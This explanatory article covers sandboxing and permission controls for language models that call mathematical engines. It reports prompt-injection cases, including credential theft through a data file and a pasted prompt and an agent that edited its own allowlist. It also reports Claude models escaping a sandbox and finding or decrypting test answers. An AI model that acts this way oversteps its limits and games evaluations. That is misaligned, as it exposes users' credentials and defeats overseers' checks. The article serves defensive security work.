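# Access control and sandboxing for language models that call solvers, computer algebra systems and code executors

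## How a language model calls an outside engine, and what can go wrong

When a task needs an exact integral or a fit to ten thousand data points, developers usually have the language model send the computation to a separate program, called an *engine*, which uses little compute and gives repeatable results. Computer algebra systems such as SageMath and Mathematica manipulate formulas exactly. SMT solvers search for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. Proof assistants such as Lean check proofs step by step, and a plain Python interpreter runs whatever program it receives. The model's request to an engine is a *tool call*, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments.

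Many of these engines accept programs, not just formulas. SageMath's language is Python with mathematical additions, so a SageMath session can open files and connect to the network. A model that writes SageMath input is therefore writing software that runs on a real machine. Engineers have three main ways to restrict that software: permission rules determine which calls run, sandboxes limit a program from outside it, and logs record what happened. All three are older than language models, and how well each works depends a good deal on where it is placed between the model and the engine.

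### The path of one call

Suppose an analyst receives a file, measurements.csv, from an outside laboratory and asks a model with a SageMath tool to fit an exponential curve to it. The tool runs on the analyst's laptop, which also holds private documents, an SSH key for logging in to other machines, and saved credentials for a cloud account.

The model first emits a structured request, then stops. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developer guide to the Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model runs on its provider's servers and has no authority on the laptop, where *authority* means everything a process can do to files, networks, other programs and accounts.

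Next, the *harness*, the ordinary software around the model, receives the model's tool calls, runs them and returns the results. It runs on the laptop under the analyst's account, so it has the analyst's authority. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement, in which the application executes the code and sends back the output. A common exception is that Anthropic runs the code for some tools on its own servers, where a stray program has whatever authority Anthropic gave the machine, not the analyst's.

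If the request is acceptable, the harness forwards it to an *MCP server*, a program that offers tools to models through the Model Context Protocol. The protocol is by now the usual choice: Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of its development kits above 400 million a month. Modelled on the example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the message for the curve fit would look roughly like this:

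```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "sage_eval",
    "arguments": {
      "code": "import numpy\ndata = numpy.loadtxt('measurements.csv', delimiter=',')\nvar('a,b,x')\nfind_fit(data, a*exp(b*x), parameters=[a,b], variables=[x])"
    }
  }
}
```

The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all tool inputs, and each tool has a schema that describes its arguments. For a tool that runs SageMath code, the schema can define the "code" argument as a string. Every SageMath program is a string, so checking inputs against this schema catches malformed requests but not harmful programs.

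A local MCP server typically starts as a subprocess of the harness and, unless someone arranges otherwise, runs with the analyst's permissions. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that the standard local connection between the harness and the server "is not a sandbox", and leaves isolation to whoever deploys the server. The server passes the string to SageMath, which reads the file, computes the fit and prints two parameters. SageMath also runs as the analyst, because a program by default inherits the account of the process that starts it. It therefore has access to the account's SSH key, although nobody decided to grant that access for a curve fit.

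The server then wraps the printed text in a result message, and the harness adds it to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. Error messages are returned the same way. The Model Context Protocol recommends giving them to the model so that it can adjust its arguments and retry, so one question from the analyst can lead to many successive calls. The model will probably begin by printing the first few lines of measurements.csv to learn what the columns mean. This puts text written by a stranger into the model's context alongside the analyst's instructions.

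### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account that includes the company's own failures, sorts the risks by whether they start with the user, the model, or an outside party.

User misuse includes carelessness as well as malice. For example, the analyst's disk is full, so the analyst tells the model to empty the old results folder through the SageMath session. Every component does what the analyst asked, and the analyst loses a year of earlier fits.

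Model misbehaviour is harm that a model causes without anyone requesting it. For example, if a fit fails to converge, the model might search the disk, find a colleague's unpublished parameters in a private folder and report those. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, look through a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise a benchmark well enough to decrypt its answer key. More capable models make fewer plain mistakes but find more ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

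An outside attacker can use the laboratory's file to steal data from the laptop without direct access to it. The file's header comments might include an instruction for any AI system that reads them to collect the credentials on the machine and send them to some address. This is *prompt injection*, in which text that reaches a model as data, or as a pasted request, steers it to an attacker's ends. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case. Instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys and send them out through a network command that the product let run without approval.

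The attacker's text can also arrive through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt that read like routine setup work. One step in it sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. Over 25 repetitions, Claude completed the theft 24 times. The model's defences rely heavily on what the user appears to want, and here the user had supplied the instruction.

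Models should not be trained to ignore all instructions found in data, because some are useful. For example, a header comment in a data file might say that the second column is in millivolts and needs dividing by 1000, and a model that ignored it would get the fit wrong. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that such an instruction differs from an attack in where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents have poor information about where text came from. Christodorescu and colleagues compare the problem to programs that load new code while running, which web browsers handle by confining the new code rather than judging whether it is malicious.

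The three sources also overlap (the employee who pasted the prompt was both a careless user and a victim), so a control that depends on identifying the cause will sometimes fail because the cause is misidentified. Limits on what the engine can reach work regardless of the cause. For example, keeping cloud credentials out of the engine's environment protects them no matter who is trying to get them.

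### Principles from 1975

The case for limiting what a program can access long predates language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles, three of which apply directly to the analyst's laptop.

*Least privilege* means that every program and every user operates with only the privileges the job needs. The curve fit needs to read one file, use some memory and processor time, and return a few lines of text, with no network access. Christodorescu and colleagues analyse eleven published attacks on AI agents and trace six at least partly to a breach of this principle. The principle is harder to apply to a model than to a phone app, whose developer knows in advance what the app is for and can declare its permissions at installation. The model's task isn't known until the analyst types it, and the next message may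 be "now compare this with last year's data", which needs a second file. The permissions then have to change while a stranger's text is already in the context.

*Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object. Approving a tool call doesn't achieve this, because one call can open a hundred files and the harness receives only the program text. Christodorescu and colleagues connect the difficulty to the *semantic gap*, the difference between what a control can observe and what an action means. Saltzer and Schroeder also insisted that the checks cover startup, recovery and maintenance, which designers easily forget. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code's startup. The program read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project, so a hostile settings file could act before the question appeared.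 The fix was to make the program wait for the user's answer before reading the settings.

*Fail-safe defaults* deny access unless a rule permits it, as an *allowlist* does. On the laptop, that means a rule granting access to measurements.csv rather than one forbidding the folder with the SSH key. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If the analyst forgets to permit a file that the fit needs, the fit fails and the analyst notices within a minute. But if access is allowed by default and the analyst forgets to forbid the folder with the cloud credentials, the fit still runs, and the analyst gets no sign of the mistake until someone steals them.

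### What has to be trusted

A *reference monitor* is a component that checks every access against a policy and cannot be bypassed or altered by the programs it checks. The operating system's kernel comes close to this for files on the laptop, because SageMath cannot open one without going through it. But the kernel's policy allows the analyst's account to read the SSH key, so SageMath, which runs under that account, can read it too.

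The harness could apply a finer policy, but on this laptop it fails the requirement about tampering, because SageMath runs under the same account and can, by default, rewrite the file that holds the harness's rules. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a similar attack on Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, in which injected text led the agent to edit its own settings and add commands to the list it could run without asking.

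The *trusted computing base* is the set of parts that must work correctly for a system to be secure. For the analyst, it includes the kernel, the harness and the harness's rule file. It also includes the model if only the model's good behaviour protects the credentials from the header comment. Christodorescu and colleagues object to relying on a model in this way. A monitor that is right 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and attackers can try repeatedly to find those failures. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

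Real models do better than that, but the problem is similar. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark of prompt injection attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, a model it has since superseded, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded, as did 5–6% of attackers who had 100 tries and could adapt. Those rates are good for one of several layers of defense, but poor if nothing else protects a cloud account.

### The confused deputy

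SageMath can open the SSH key the same way it opens measurements.csv, by naming the file. Security researchers call this *ambient authority*. A process's rights apply automatically to whatever it names, and the process never has to specify which right it is using or for whom it is acting.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows how a program can use its own permissions to do something its user isn't allowed to do. Its example is a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so it replaced the billing records with debugging output.

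Hardy argued that the compiler drew its authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. One possible fix, checking file names, would have broken legitimate uses. Another fix, a new system call, let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but it soon proved too crude because some applications needed more than two. Hardy favoured the *capability*, a token that both identifies an object and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no capability for the billing file could not have passed one on.

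The laptop case closely resembles Tymshare's. The author of the header comment has no right to the credentials and can only name the file that holds them. The model writes that name into a program, and SageMath opens the file with the analyst's authority. The laptop case is worse in one respect, because Hardy's compiler was fixed code that a programmer could correct, while the model writes a new program for every call. Hardy's remedy still works for the engine. The harness can open measurements.csv itself and pass SageMath the open file, with no right to open anything else, so SageMath can't open the file named in the header comment.

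### Where a control can sit

How much any control has to stop depends on what the engine can do besides mathematics. Beyond that, the candidates roughly follow the call's own order:

1. At the engine's input, a developer can narrow the language until a call can state a fitting problem but cannot open a file of its choosing.
2. In the harness, a policy can allow the call, refuse it, or hold it for the analyst's approval.
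3. Around the engine's process, a sandbox can limit which files and system functions the running program reaches.
4. At the sandbox's edge, *egress control* limits which network destinations and requests the program may use. Keeping credentials outside, and tracking where untrusted data has gone, belong at the same border.
5. On the return path, a separate program can check the answer, for instance by recomputing how far the fitted curve lies from the measurements.
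6. Alongside all of these, a log can record each call and its result for someone to read later.

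## What mathematical engines can do besides mathematics

Most mathematical engines can open files and start other programs, and many can also use the network. PARI/GP, a free computer algebra system for number theory, is typical. Its *Programming in GP* documents a function that runs any Unix shell command. Other functions read and write files, load compiled libraries, and look up environment variables, where developers often keep access keys. Some solvers accept only problems stated in a fixed format, so their input can do much less damage.

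### The engines compared

The table lists ten engines, roughly in order from those whose input can do the least to those whose input can do the most. Unmarked entries are based on the makers' manuals and, for SageMath, on *Securing the Sage Notebook* (Aner, 2010). Entries marked with an asterisk are based on general knowledge of the software, and an asterisk on an engine's name applies to its whole row.

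| Engine | Files | Other programs | Network | Packages or embedded code | Official restricted mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers* | Can write output to a chosen file | No command in the standard format | No command in the standard format | None in the standard format | Varies by solver |
| Answer-set solvers (clingo)* | Reads other problem files | Through embedded code | Through embedded code | Python or Lua, if the installed copy supports them | No switch, but some copies leave out Python and Lua |
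| PARI/GP | Reads and writes | Yes | Through other programs | GP scripts and compiled libraries | "secure" setting, off by default |
| Singular* | Reads and writes | Yes | Through links to other machines | Libraries | Startup option that disables shell commands |
| Maple | Reads and writes | Yes | Yes* | Maple libraries and external libraries | "Engine security" |
| Mathematica* | Reads and writes | Yes | Yes | Packages, compiled libraries, Python code | webMathematica, the web-server version, screens input |
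| Lean* | Reads and writes | Yes | At least through other programs | Lean packages, and code that runs during checking | None |
| SymPy* | Through Python | Through Python | Through Python | Any Python code | None |
| Python* | Reads and writes | Yes | Yes | Any Python package | None (the developers withdrew an early one) |
| SageMath | Reads and writes | Yes, including a shell | Yes | Python, Singular, GAP and others | None* |

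SMT solvers are at the narrow end because their standard input format, SMT-LIB, contains little except a problem and a few commands for solving it. For example:

```
(declare-const x Int)
(assert (and (> x 0) (< x 10)))
(assert (> (* x x) 50))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

An SMT solver can be given a problem such as finding a whole number between 0 and 10 whose square is more than 50, and it might return 8. Its input format has no command for starting a program or opening a connection, but a hostile file could still make the solver run for days or overwrite an important file with its output. An SMT solver isn't much use for fitting an exponential curve to ten thousand noisy measurements, so an analyst with that kind of laboratory data needs a more general tool.

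Answer-set solvers find sets of facts that satisfy a list of logical rules, and people use them for problems such as timetabling. Clingo, a widely used one, lets a problem file contain Python or Lua code if the installed copy supports it. That code can do whatever Python or Lua can, even though the input to answer-set solvers looks about as narrow as SMT-LIB.

The algebra systems in the middle of the table have their own programming languages. People think of Lean as a proof checker, but it is also a general programming language, and a Lean file can run code while Lean is checking it. Voss (2025) asked about this on the Lean community's forum, in *Can Lean REPL/LeanInteract be sandboxed?*. Voss was sending users' plain-language text to a language model and running the Lean code that came back. Voss suspected that this allowed arbitrary code execution, and nobody in the thread disagreed. One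 reply pointed to landrun, a Linux sandboxing tool that Lean's main mathematical library uses in its automated builds, and another to a Docker container.

SymPy is an algebra library for Python. Its usual function for turning text into a formula passes the text through Python's own evaluator, so a supposed formula can run Python code. SymPy's documentation warns against using the function on untrusted text. SageMath adds a collection of other engines to everything in Python. In practice it can do little more than Python, which can start any of those engines if they are on the machine.

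A model's access depends on the interface as much as the engine. Developers often call the SMT solver Z3 through a Python library. If the model writes the whole Python script, it can do anything Python can, even though Z3 receives only constraints. Conversely, a developer could put PARI/GP behind a tool that accepts one integer and returns its prime factors. As long as the tool checks that its input is an integer, the model cannot reach PARI/GP's shell command.

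### Why "use the algebra system" can mean "run any program"

Suppose the analyst's harness lets the model use SageMath freely but asks for approval before any shell command. A SageMath program can start a shell itself, and Aner lists the Unix shell among the back ends that Sage can use for a calculation. The harness allows the call to the SageMath tool, and the shell command runs inside that call without approval, because the approval rule covers only shell commands that the model requests directly.

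Even an engine with a narrower range of features than SageMath can do more than mathematics if it has a single function that starts other programs. Magma, a commercial algebra system, can open a pipe to a shell command and exchange data with it. GAP, a group theory system that SageMath also uses, has a package whose functions correspond to the operating system's calls for handling files and network sockets.

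Even without such a function, the ability to write files can be enough. Guninski (2019), in *pari/gp arbitrary file write*, reported that a script for PARI/GP 2.9.1 could write to arbitrary files and therefore run arbitrary code. Computers run some files automatically, for instance when a user logs in or a program starts, so a script that can change one of those files can have its own instructions run after the engine has closed.

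Some mathematical engines can also run shell commands by loading compiled libraries. According to PARI/GP's manual, its function for loading libraries makes its function for shell commands obsolete, because the standard C library already contains an equivalent. Removing only the shell function would leave much the same ability in place.

Engines can also call each other. The PARI group publishes guides to using PARI from within Mathematica and to calling outside programs from PARI/GP. If the analyst approves Mathematica on a laptop with both installed, the approval may in effect cover PARI/GP too, along with any program PARI/GP can start. It is therefore hard to tell what the model can do from the name of the approved engine. It is more useful to know what the process running the engine is allowed to do.

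### Why engines have these functions

Engine makers added these functions because mathematicians need them. The analyst's curve fit, for example, has to read measurements.csv. If SageMath couldn't open files, the model would have to copy ten thousand data points into the tool call, which would be slow and expensive, and the model might miscopy some. Plotting often means writing an image file or starting a separate program. Maplesoft's *The Maple Command and Command-line Options* explains that Maple searches the system's list of program folders for helpers such as the plot driver.

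Mathematicians can call other programs from a mathematical engine instead of rewriting good software. PARI/GP's *How to use extern* demonstrates this with mwrank, John Cremona's program for elliptic curves. Given a curve with rational coefficients, mwrank computes its rank, which is the number of independent rational points of infinite order, and finds points that generate a large part of the group of rational points. The guide defines a short PARI/GP function that converts the curve's five coefficients to text, passes them to mwrank through a shell command, and evaluates the output. The output for one sample curve is a rank of 2 and two points, (1, 1) and (3/4, 7/8). Avoiding the shell command would require integrating the two programs more tightly, which the guide recommends only for heavier use.

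When PARI/GP calls the external program mwrank, it evaluates the reply as though someone had typed it into the session, so a tampered copy of mwrank could return commands instead of an answer.

Speed is another reason mathematical engines can do more than mathematics. *An introduction to gp2c*, by Allombert and Pacetti, describes a tool that translates PARI/GP routines into C so that they run faster. The user then loads the compiled result back into the session. Speed also explains why PARI/GP has more than one way to write a file, and anyone who wants to block file writing has to find them all. In a test in the PARI/GP manual, the simple function took 240 milliseconds to write 100,000 lines one at a time, and a lower-level set of functions took 24 milliseconds.

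Removing these functions therefore makes an engine worse at mathematics. *Securing Notebooks*, an article from the notebook software project nteract, makes a similar point about notebooks (documents that contain runnable code) with its subtitle, "Remote Code Execution is the Feature."

### Official restricted modes

A few engines have an official mode that switches off the riskier functions. Maple's is the most detailed of those in the table. According to Maplesoft, a user can list which files Maple may read, which it may write, and which external libraries it may load, and can add exceptions to each list. A separate switch controls calls to the operating system. Another option limits processor time and memory, independently of the security mode.

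Maple also applies stricter settings to documents from less trusted sources. Maplesoft's *MapleCloud Best Practices* lists the defaults for documents opened from MapleCloud, the company's sharing service. Engine security is on, no files are writable, and code in the document doesn't run automatically. These defaults suit the analyst's problem fairly well, since the measurements also came from someone else. But they depend on the document being labeled as coming from MapleCloud, and a program that a model has just written has no such label.

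PARI/GP's *GP defaults* describes a setting called "secure", off by default, that disables the functions for running shell commands. PARI/GP asks for confirmation before a user or script can turn it off. The description mentions no limit on reading files, so "secure" may not protect an SSH key on an analyst's laptop from being read.

Two messages to PARI/GP's mailing list show different reactions to its "secure" setting. Sac-Epée (2010), in *Re: Writing into a file*, had a program that saved results inside a loop. With the setting on, PARI/GP stopped at the first write and waited for someone to press return, so the program couldn't run unattended. One of PARI/GP's developers explained how to turn the setting off, and Sac-Epée gladly did. Gélinas (2019), in *Re: On saving clicks and keystrokes everyday*, was happy to have it on, even though it had blocked a harmless command that prints the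 date, because the same function could let ransomware onto the disk. Both reactions are reasonable, since Sac-Epée was running a program whose source was known, while Gélinas was thinking about scripts in general.

Some products restrict input before it reaches the engine. STACK, an online system for mathematics tests, sends students' answers to the algebra system Maxima. STACK's *Security-map* gives the example of a student who answers a question with a command to delete files. STACK therefore sorts Maxima's functions into those forbidden to everyone, those available to teachers and those available to students, and it allows only the last group in students' answers. This works because a test question needs a small and predictable part of Maxima, while research tends to need more.

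### The Sage Notebook threat model

Long before language models wrote SageMath programs, human users posed a similar problem for the Sage project. The Sage Notebook was a website through which users ran SageMath on someone else's server, and the project offered a free public instance. Aner examined the notebook's security in a master's project at Royal Holloway, University of London, submitted in September 2009. Aner's analysis is still a good guide to the problem because it starts from the fact that users may run any code they like.

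Aner used a method that Microsoft had developed, which has four steps:

1. Draw a diagram of the system's parts and the data that flows between them, and mark each *trust boundary*, a line where data passes between parts with different levels of trust.
2. Go through each part and ask whether an attacker could impersonate someone, tamper with data, deny having done something, read secrets, make the system unavailable, or gain extra privileges.
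3. Rate each threat high, medium or low, according to how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
4. Suggest ways to reduce it.

Aner also read parts of the code and experimented with a working installation. The resulting list had 35 threats to the notebook, 11 rated high, 9 medium and 15 low. The ratings are one person's judgement, though Aner shared them with the Sage developers for comment. Aner cautioned against reading much into the counts, because one fix can remove several threats. For example, encrypting the connection between users and the server, which the notebook already supported, would have dealt with many of them.

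The harder threats came from users' code. An ordinary website can check that a date looks like a date and reject anything else. Aner found it "extremely difficult" to tell valid input from malicious input in Sage, because formulas and programs don't follow any fixed pattern. A program that opens a file and writes a million numbers to it could be saving a table of primes or destroying someone's results, depending on which file it opens and who owns it. Aner also warned that a cruder filter that blocks suspicious characters could break the notebook, since mathematical formulas use many of the same characters.

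Honest users can also exhaust the server's resources with just an endless loop or an enormous matrix. Aner rated resource exhaustion as a high threat and thought it more likely to come from mistakes and experiments than from attacks.

#### Separating the notebook from the processors

The system's two main parts were the notebook, which handled accounts, passwords and saved worksheets, and the processors, which ran the calculations. Aner drew a trust boundary between them because the processors ran whatever users sent. But a default installation put both on the same machine, where a user's program could open the notebook's files, change other people's worksheets, and interfere with the notebook itself. The analyst's laptop has the same weakness, with the harness in place of the notebook and SageMath in place of the processors.

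Moving the processors to another machine doesn't solve this if both machines still share a file system. Aner therefore recommended also removing the shared storage and giving each processor only its own temporary space.

The notebook saved worksheets in Python's "pickle" format, and loading a pickle file can run code hidden inside it. A user who uploaded a doctored worksheet could therefore run code in the notebook without going through a processor. The same caution applies to a harness that loads saved results from an engine.

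#### Recommended mitigations

Aner's main recommendation was to run the processors on a separate machine, or in a virtual machine if that was too expensive. A virtual machine also has the advantage of being disposable. The processors normally kept no permanent data, so an operator could restart them from a clean copy, and the more often this happened, the less time an intruder would have. Aner further recommended:

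- a different operating-system account for each process, with access to as few files as possible
- limits on processor time, memory, disk space, threads and network connections
- a firewall between the processors and both the notebook and the outside world
- a narrow list of permitted functions for some users
- logs on a separate machine, where a user's program couldn't alter them

Aner advised combining several of these defenses because each has gaps. Attackers can sometimes escape from a virtual machine, and a firewall doesn't protect files on the same disk. Lists of permitted functions are better than lists of forbidden ones, but Aner didn't think either was guaranteed to keep malicious code out.

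Aner expected the Sage project to adopt perhaps only a small part of these security measures. Its members valued openness and wanted to give users more power, and the notebook even let people put scripts in worksheets that ran in other users' browsers. Restricting such freedom would be a real loss for a public mathematics service, so some of the project's reluctance was probably justified.

Other notebook software had similar problems. nteract's article describes a 2014 flaw in the IPython Notebook, the predecessor of the widely used Jupyter Notebook, that let a malicious website run code on a visitor's computer until the developers fixed it. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (2024) catalogued threats to Jupyter at supercomputing centres, where ransomware and data theft were among the main concerns. The problems Aner found were therefore probably not unique to one young project.

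### When a model writes the input

Aner suggested giving more freedom to users the operator trusts, and STACK lets teachers use more functions than students. Both assume that whoever sends the input also wrote it. This is often false when a model sits between the user and the engine. For example, a header comment from the laboratory may have influenced the program that runs under the analyst's account.

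People also stop reading the input when a model writes it, whereas a Sage user in 2009 usually knew what they had typed. *MCP SageMath Server*, by GaloisHLee, provides a tool that saves any SageMath program from a model to a temporary file and runs it. The sample configuration approves this tool in advance, so users who copy the configuration aren't asked about each program. GaloisHLee warns that the tool can run arbitrary code, and advises using it only in trusted environments, with a container or sandbox and resource limits where needed. By default the server stops a program after ten seconds, which ends infinite loops but leaves more than enough time to copy an SSH key.

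Safeguards that wait for a person work badly when a language model calls the engine. In the case Sac-Epée described, PARI/GP paused until someone pressed return. If a harness runs PARI/GP in the background, nobody is there to press return, and the calculation hangs until it times out. If the harness lets the model type into the session, the model can press return itself without a person confirming.

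Models also retry after errors, so a model that fails to write a file one way may try another. Its training data probably included the manuals for these engines, so it may try alternatives that the developer who wrote the restriction didn't know about. Disabling functions one at a time is therefore risky.

Restriction is easier in one respect when the user is a model, because a model can switch between narrow tools with little trouble. Human mathematicians want a full language because they don't know what they will need next and dislike learning a separate tool for every job. The developer could give the model one tool that fits a curve to data in a file the analyst has chosen, another that factors integers, and a full SageMath session, under much stricter isolation, only for tasks that need it. Most requests might then never reach the full language.

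## Restricting the language the engine accepts

A developer can restrict an engine's input in four ways. The model can fill in fixed fields, or write in a format that has few commands beyond those for stating a problem. If the model needs to write programs, a filter can inspect each one before it runs, or the engine can block risky functions when a program calls them.

| Design | What the model sends | What the software checks | What it refuses | Mathematics lost |
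|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed request | The name of an operation and some values | Whether the operation is on a list and the values have the right types | Unknown operations and unsuitable values | Anything without a tool of its own |
| Fixed problem format | A problem in DIMACS or SMT-LIB | Whether the text follows the format | Anything except a problem and a few commands | Anything hard to state as logical constraints |
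| Filtered general language | A program | The program's structure, before it runs | Names and constructions outside the rules | Work that needs files, extra packages or other engines |
| Engine's restricted mode | A program | Each risky operation, while the program runs | Operations that the mode switches off | Work that depends on those operations |

### Typed requests

In a *typed request*, the model picks an operation from a list and supplies values of set types, and the developer's own code does the rest. Most of the 40 tools in XBP Europe's SageMath MCP Server work roughly this way. (It is a different program from the similarly named one by GaloisHLee.) Glama's *SageMath MCP Server*, a directory page that carries the project's own description, lists an elliptic curve tool with six operations. To get the rank of the curve y² + y = x³ − x, the model sends:

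```json
{
  "name": "elliptic_curve_operation",
  "arguments": {
    "operation": "rank",
    "coefficients": [0, 0, 1, -1, 0]
  }
}
```

When an engine accepts only a restricted language, the model might ask about the wrong curve, but it can't pass a file name or a command. It can still request too much computation. A 300-digit integer is a valid input to a factoring tool, but a laptop would never finish factoring some integers of that size. nanohub-mcp's *Security and input hardening*, a guide for developers who offer scientific functions to models, therefore tells them to validate a request's inputs and check how much computation it would need.

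Many of the server's other tools are less narrow, because they accept a formula or a SageMath expression that builds a group or a graph. The server inserts this text into a program of its own. It used to check the finished program but treat the inserted text as an ordinary string, so some strings could reach the operating system. According to the version 0.6.1 documentation in Socket's *sagemath-mcp*, the server now checks each inserted expression separately. The tool's schema could not have caught such strings, because schemas "improve behavior but are not authorization or validation", according to nanohub-mcp.

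Even an integer field can give wrong values, because many programs store JSON numbers in a form that is exact only up to about 2⁵³. One such client showed the 30th Bell number, the number of ways to divide 30 objects into groups, with its last eight digits wrong and no error message. The server now takes and returns such large integers as strings of digits.

Typed requests can express only what the developer foresaw. None of the server's 40 tools fits a curve, for example. A developer could add one with three fields: a file the analyst selected, a type of curve from a short list, and starting values for the parameters. That would handle the exponential fit, but not data that need the sum of two exponentials. The server's typed tools also start from a blank session each time, so they can't use a matrix that the model built earlier. For such work, the documentation recommends evaluate_sage,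 a tool that accepts SageMath programs.

### Fixed problem formats

DIMACS is the usual input format for SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. A complete problem can be as short as this:

```
p cnf 3 2
1 -3 0
-1 2 3 0
```

The first line gives the number of variables (three) and conditions (two). The second line means that variable 1 is true or variable 3 is false, and the zero marks the end of the condition. To check the file, a program only has to confirm that every entry after the first line is a whole number from −3 to 3 and that each condition ends with a zero. It can reject anything else without working out what the text was meant to do.

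SMT-LIB needs slightly more attention because it has commands, some of which can set options that send output to a file. A developer can prevent the model from using these to overwrite files by allowing only the commands for declaring unknowns, asserting constraints, and asking for a solution. If a harness pastes text from the model into a larger SMT-LIB file, that text might end one command and begin another, so the check for allowed commands has to run on the assembled file.

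These formats suit timetables, circuit checking and many combinatorial problems. The analyst's curve is harder to express, because DIMACS has no numerical quantities and standard SMT-LIB has no exponential function, although some solvers add one.

A small file can also keep a solver running almost indefinitely. For example, a DIMACS file with 380 variables and 3,630 clauses can encode the problem of fitting 20 pigeons into 19 holes with no two sharing a hole. A person sees at once that this is impossible, but a typical SAT solver without special methods for this kind of problem won't finish in any useful time. The solver therefore still needs limits on time and memory.

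### The LangChain calculator

A more flexible fitting tool would let the model supply a formula, such as a*exp(b*x). This is safer than accepting a program only if the software that turns the text into a calculation can't run anything else. The easiest way to do the calculation in Python is to pass the text to Python itself, which can also run code that isn't a formula. This approach caused security problems three times in LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models.

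LangChain's calculator, LLMMathChain, asked a model to translate a question into Python and then ran the answer with *exec*, a built-in function that runs text as a program. Anyone who could get the model to write a different program could run it on the application's machine. GitLab's advisory *CVE-2023-29374*, dated 5 April 2023, covers all LangChain versions up to 0.0.131 and rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. The score reflects the damage an attack could do and doesn't indicate whether one took place.

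The advisories differ on which version of LangChain fixed the flaw. CIRCL's *pysec-2023-18* (2023) gives version 0.0.132, while Safety, another vulnerability database, gives 0.0.142. GitLab lists no fixed version. If Safety is right, a developer who relied on CIRCL's advisory and installed version 0.0.135 still had the flaw.

A later version of the calculator passed the model's text to NumExpr, a library for fast arithmetic on large arrays. An attacker could again run arbitrary code, because NumExpr called Python's *eval*, which evaluates text as a Python expression, without properly screening the text first. NumExpr must have seemed a sensible restriction because people use it for numerical expressions, not general programming. Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631* dates the discovery of the flaw to July 2023, and GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) followed on 1 September, with the same severity score.

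NumExpr's developers acted first, adding an input filter in version 2.8.5 and releasing a revised filter by 12 September. LangChain then made NumExpr an optional part of the installation in version 0.0.308. CERN's list of releases, *langchain 1.2.15*, dates that version to 4 October. The change helped people who never used the calculator, but LangChain's later source code shows that the calculator still needed NumExpr, so its safety depended on which version of NumExpr the machine had.

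On 5 October, a day after that release, LangChain's developers added a component for symbolic mathematics that passed text to SymPy's conversion function, which also uses eval. OSV's *CVE-2024-46946* (2024) recorded this flaw, the third, almost a year later, again with a score of 9.8.

In the second and third cases, the developers seem to have judged a library by its purpose and overlooked the danger in how it read its input. A safer evaluator parses the formula itself, accepts only numbers, operators and approved functions, and never passes the text to the host language's interpreter. Such an evaluator still needs careful implementation. In November 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in expr-eval JavaScript library can lead to arbitrary code execution* (2025) described a similar flaw in a library built to parse and evaluate mathematical expressions.

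### Restrictions built into the engine

NumExpr's repair added a small set of restrictions on its input. According to NumExpr's *Release Notes*, version 2.8.5 refuses double underscores, colons, semicolons and almost every use of a dot to reach an attribute (a value or function attached to an object).

This filter looks for patterns in the text, and it soon rejected ordinary mathematics. McLeod (2023), in *ANN*, the announcement of version 2.8.6, explained that the filter had been blocking some numbers in scientific notation, as well as variables that the data library pandas relied on. It probably blocked the numbers because the dot in a number such as 2.5e3 resembles the dot before an attribute. Version 2.8.7 loosened the rules again. Users can switch the filter off with an environment variable, and some presumably did so while it was blocking their numbers.

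The restricted modes in PARI/GP and Maple check operations as the program runs, which is better than filtering the program beforehand. When a program calls a function that runs a shell command, the engine checks the setting and refuses the call, regardless of how the program reached the function or whether the function's name appears in the text. The engine also has the name of any file the program tries to open, so Maple can permit measurements.csv and refuse the SSH key. A filter that runs before the program often can't distinguish the two, because the program may not compute the file name until it runs.

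Such a mode also has to restrict the loading of compiled libraries, because their code bypasses the engine's checks, and the program must not be able to turn the mode off. How much the mode limits mathematical work depends on what it disables. For example, with PARI/GP's "secure" setting on, a model cannot pass an elliptic curve to mwrank through a shell command.

#### Accepting only what computes to a number

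Mathematica's Interpreter function converts text into an object of a chosen type. Schrier's *Accurate and safe LLM numerical calculations using Interpreter and LLMTool* uses it to give a model a calculator on the user's own machine. Schrier assigns the type "ComputedNumber" to the tool's single input field. The request is therefore typed, but the type is broad enough to include any expression that computes to a number.

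In Schrier's tests, the tool accepted 1+Sin[3.2 Pi], returning 0.412215, and also accepted the integral of x from 0 to 1. The indefinite integral of x failed because its result is a formula. An input that added 1 to the command for quitting the session also failed. GPT-4 alone gave 1 + sin(7.8/π) as about 1.01228, but with the tool it gave the correct value, 1.61215.

The restriction removes most symbolic algebra, which is much of the reason for using Mathematica. Schrier mentions other types that would restore some of it, including types for mathematical expressions and quantities with units. With "ComputedNumber", the model would probably have to request the two parameters of a curve fit one at a time.

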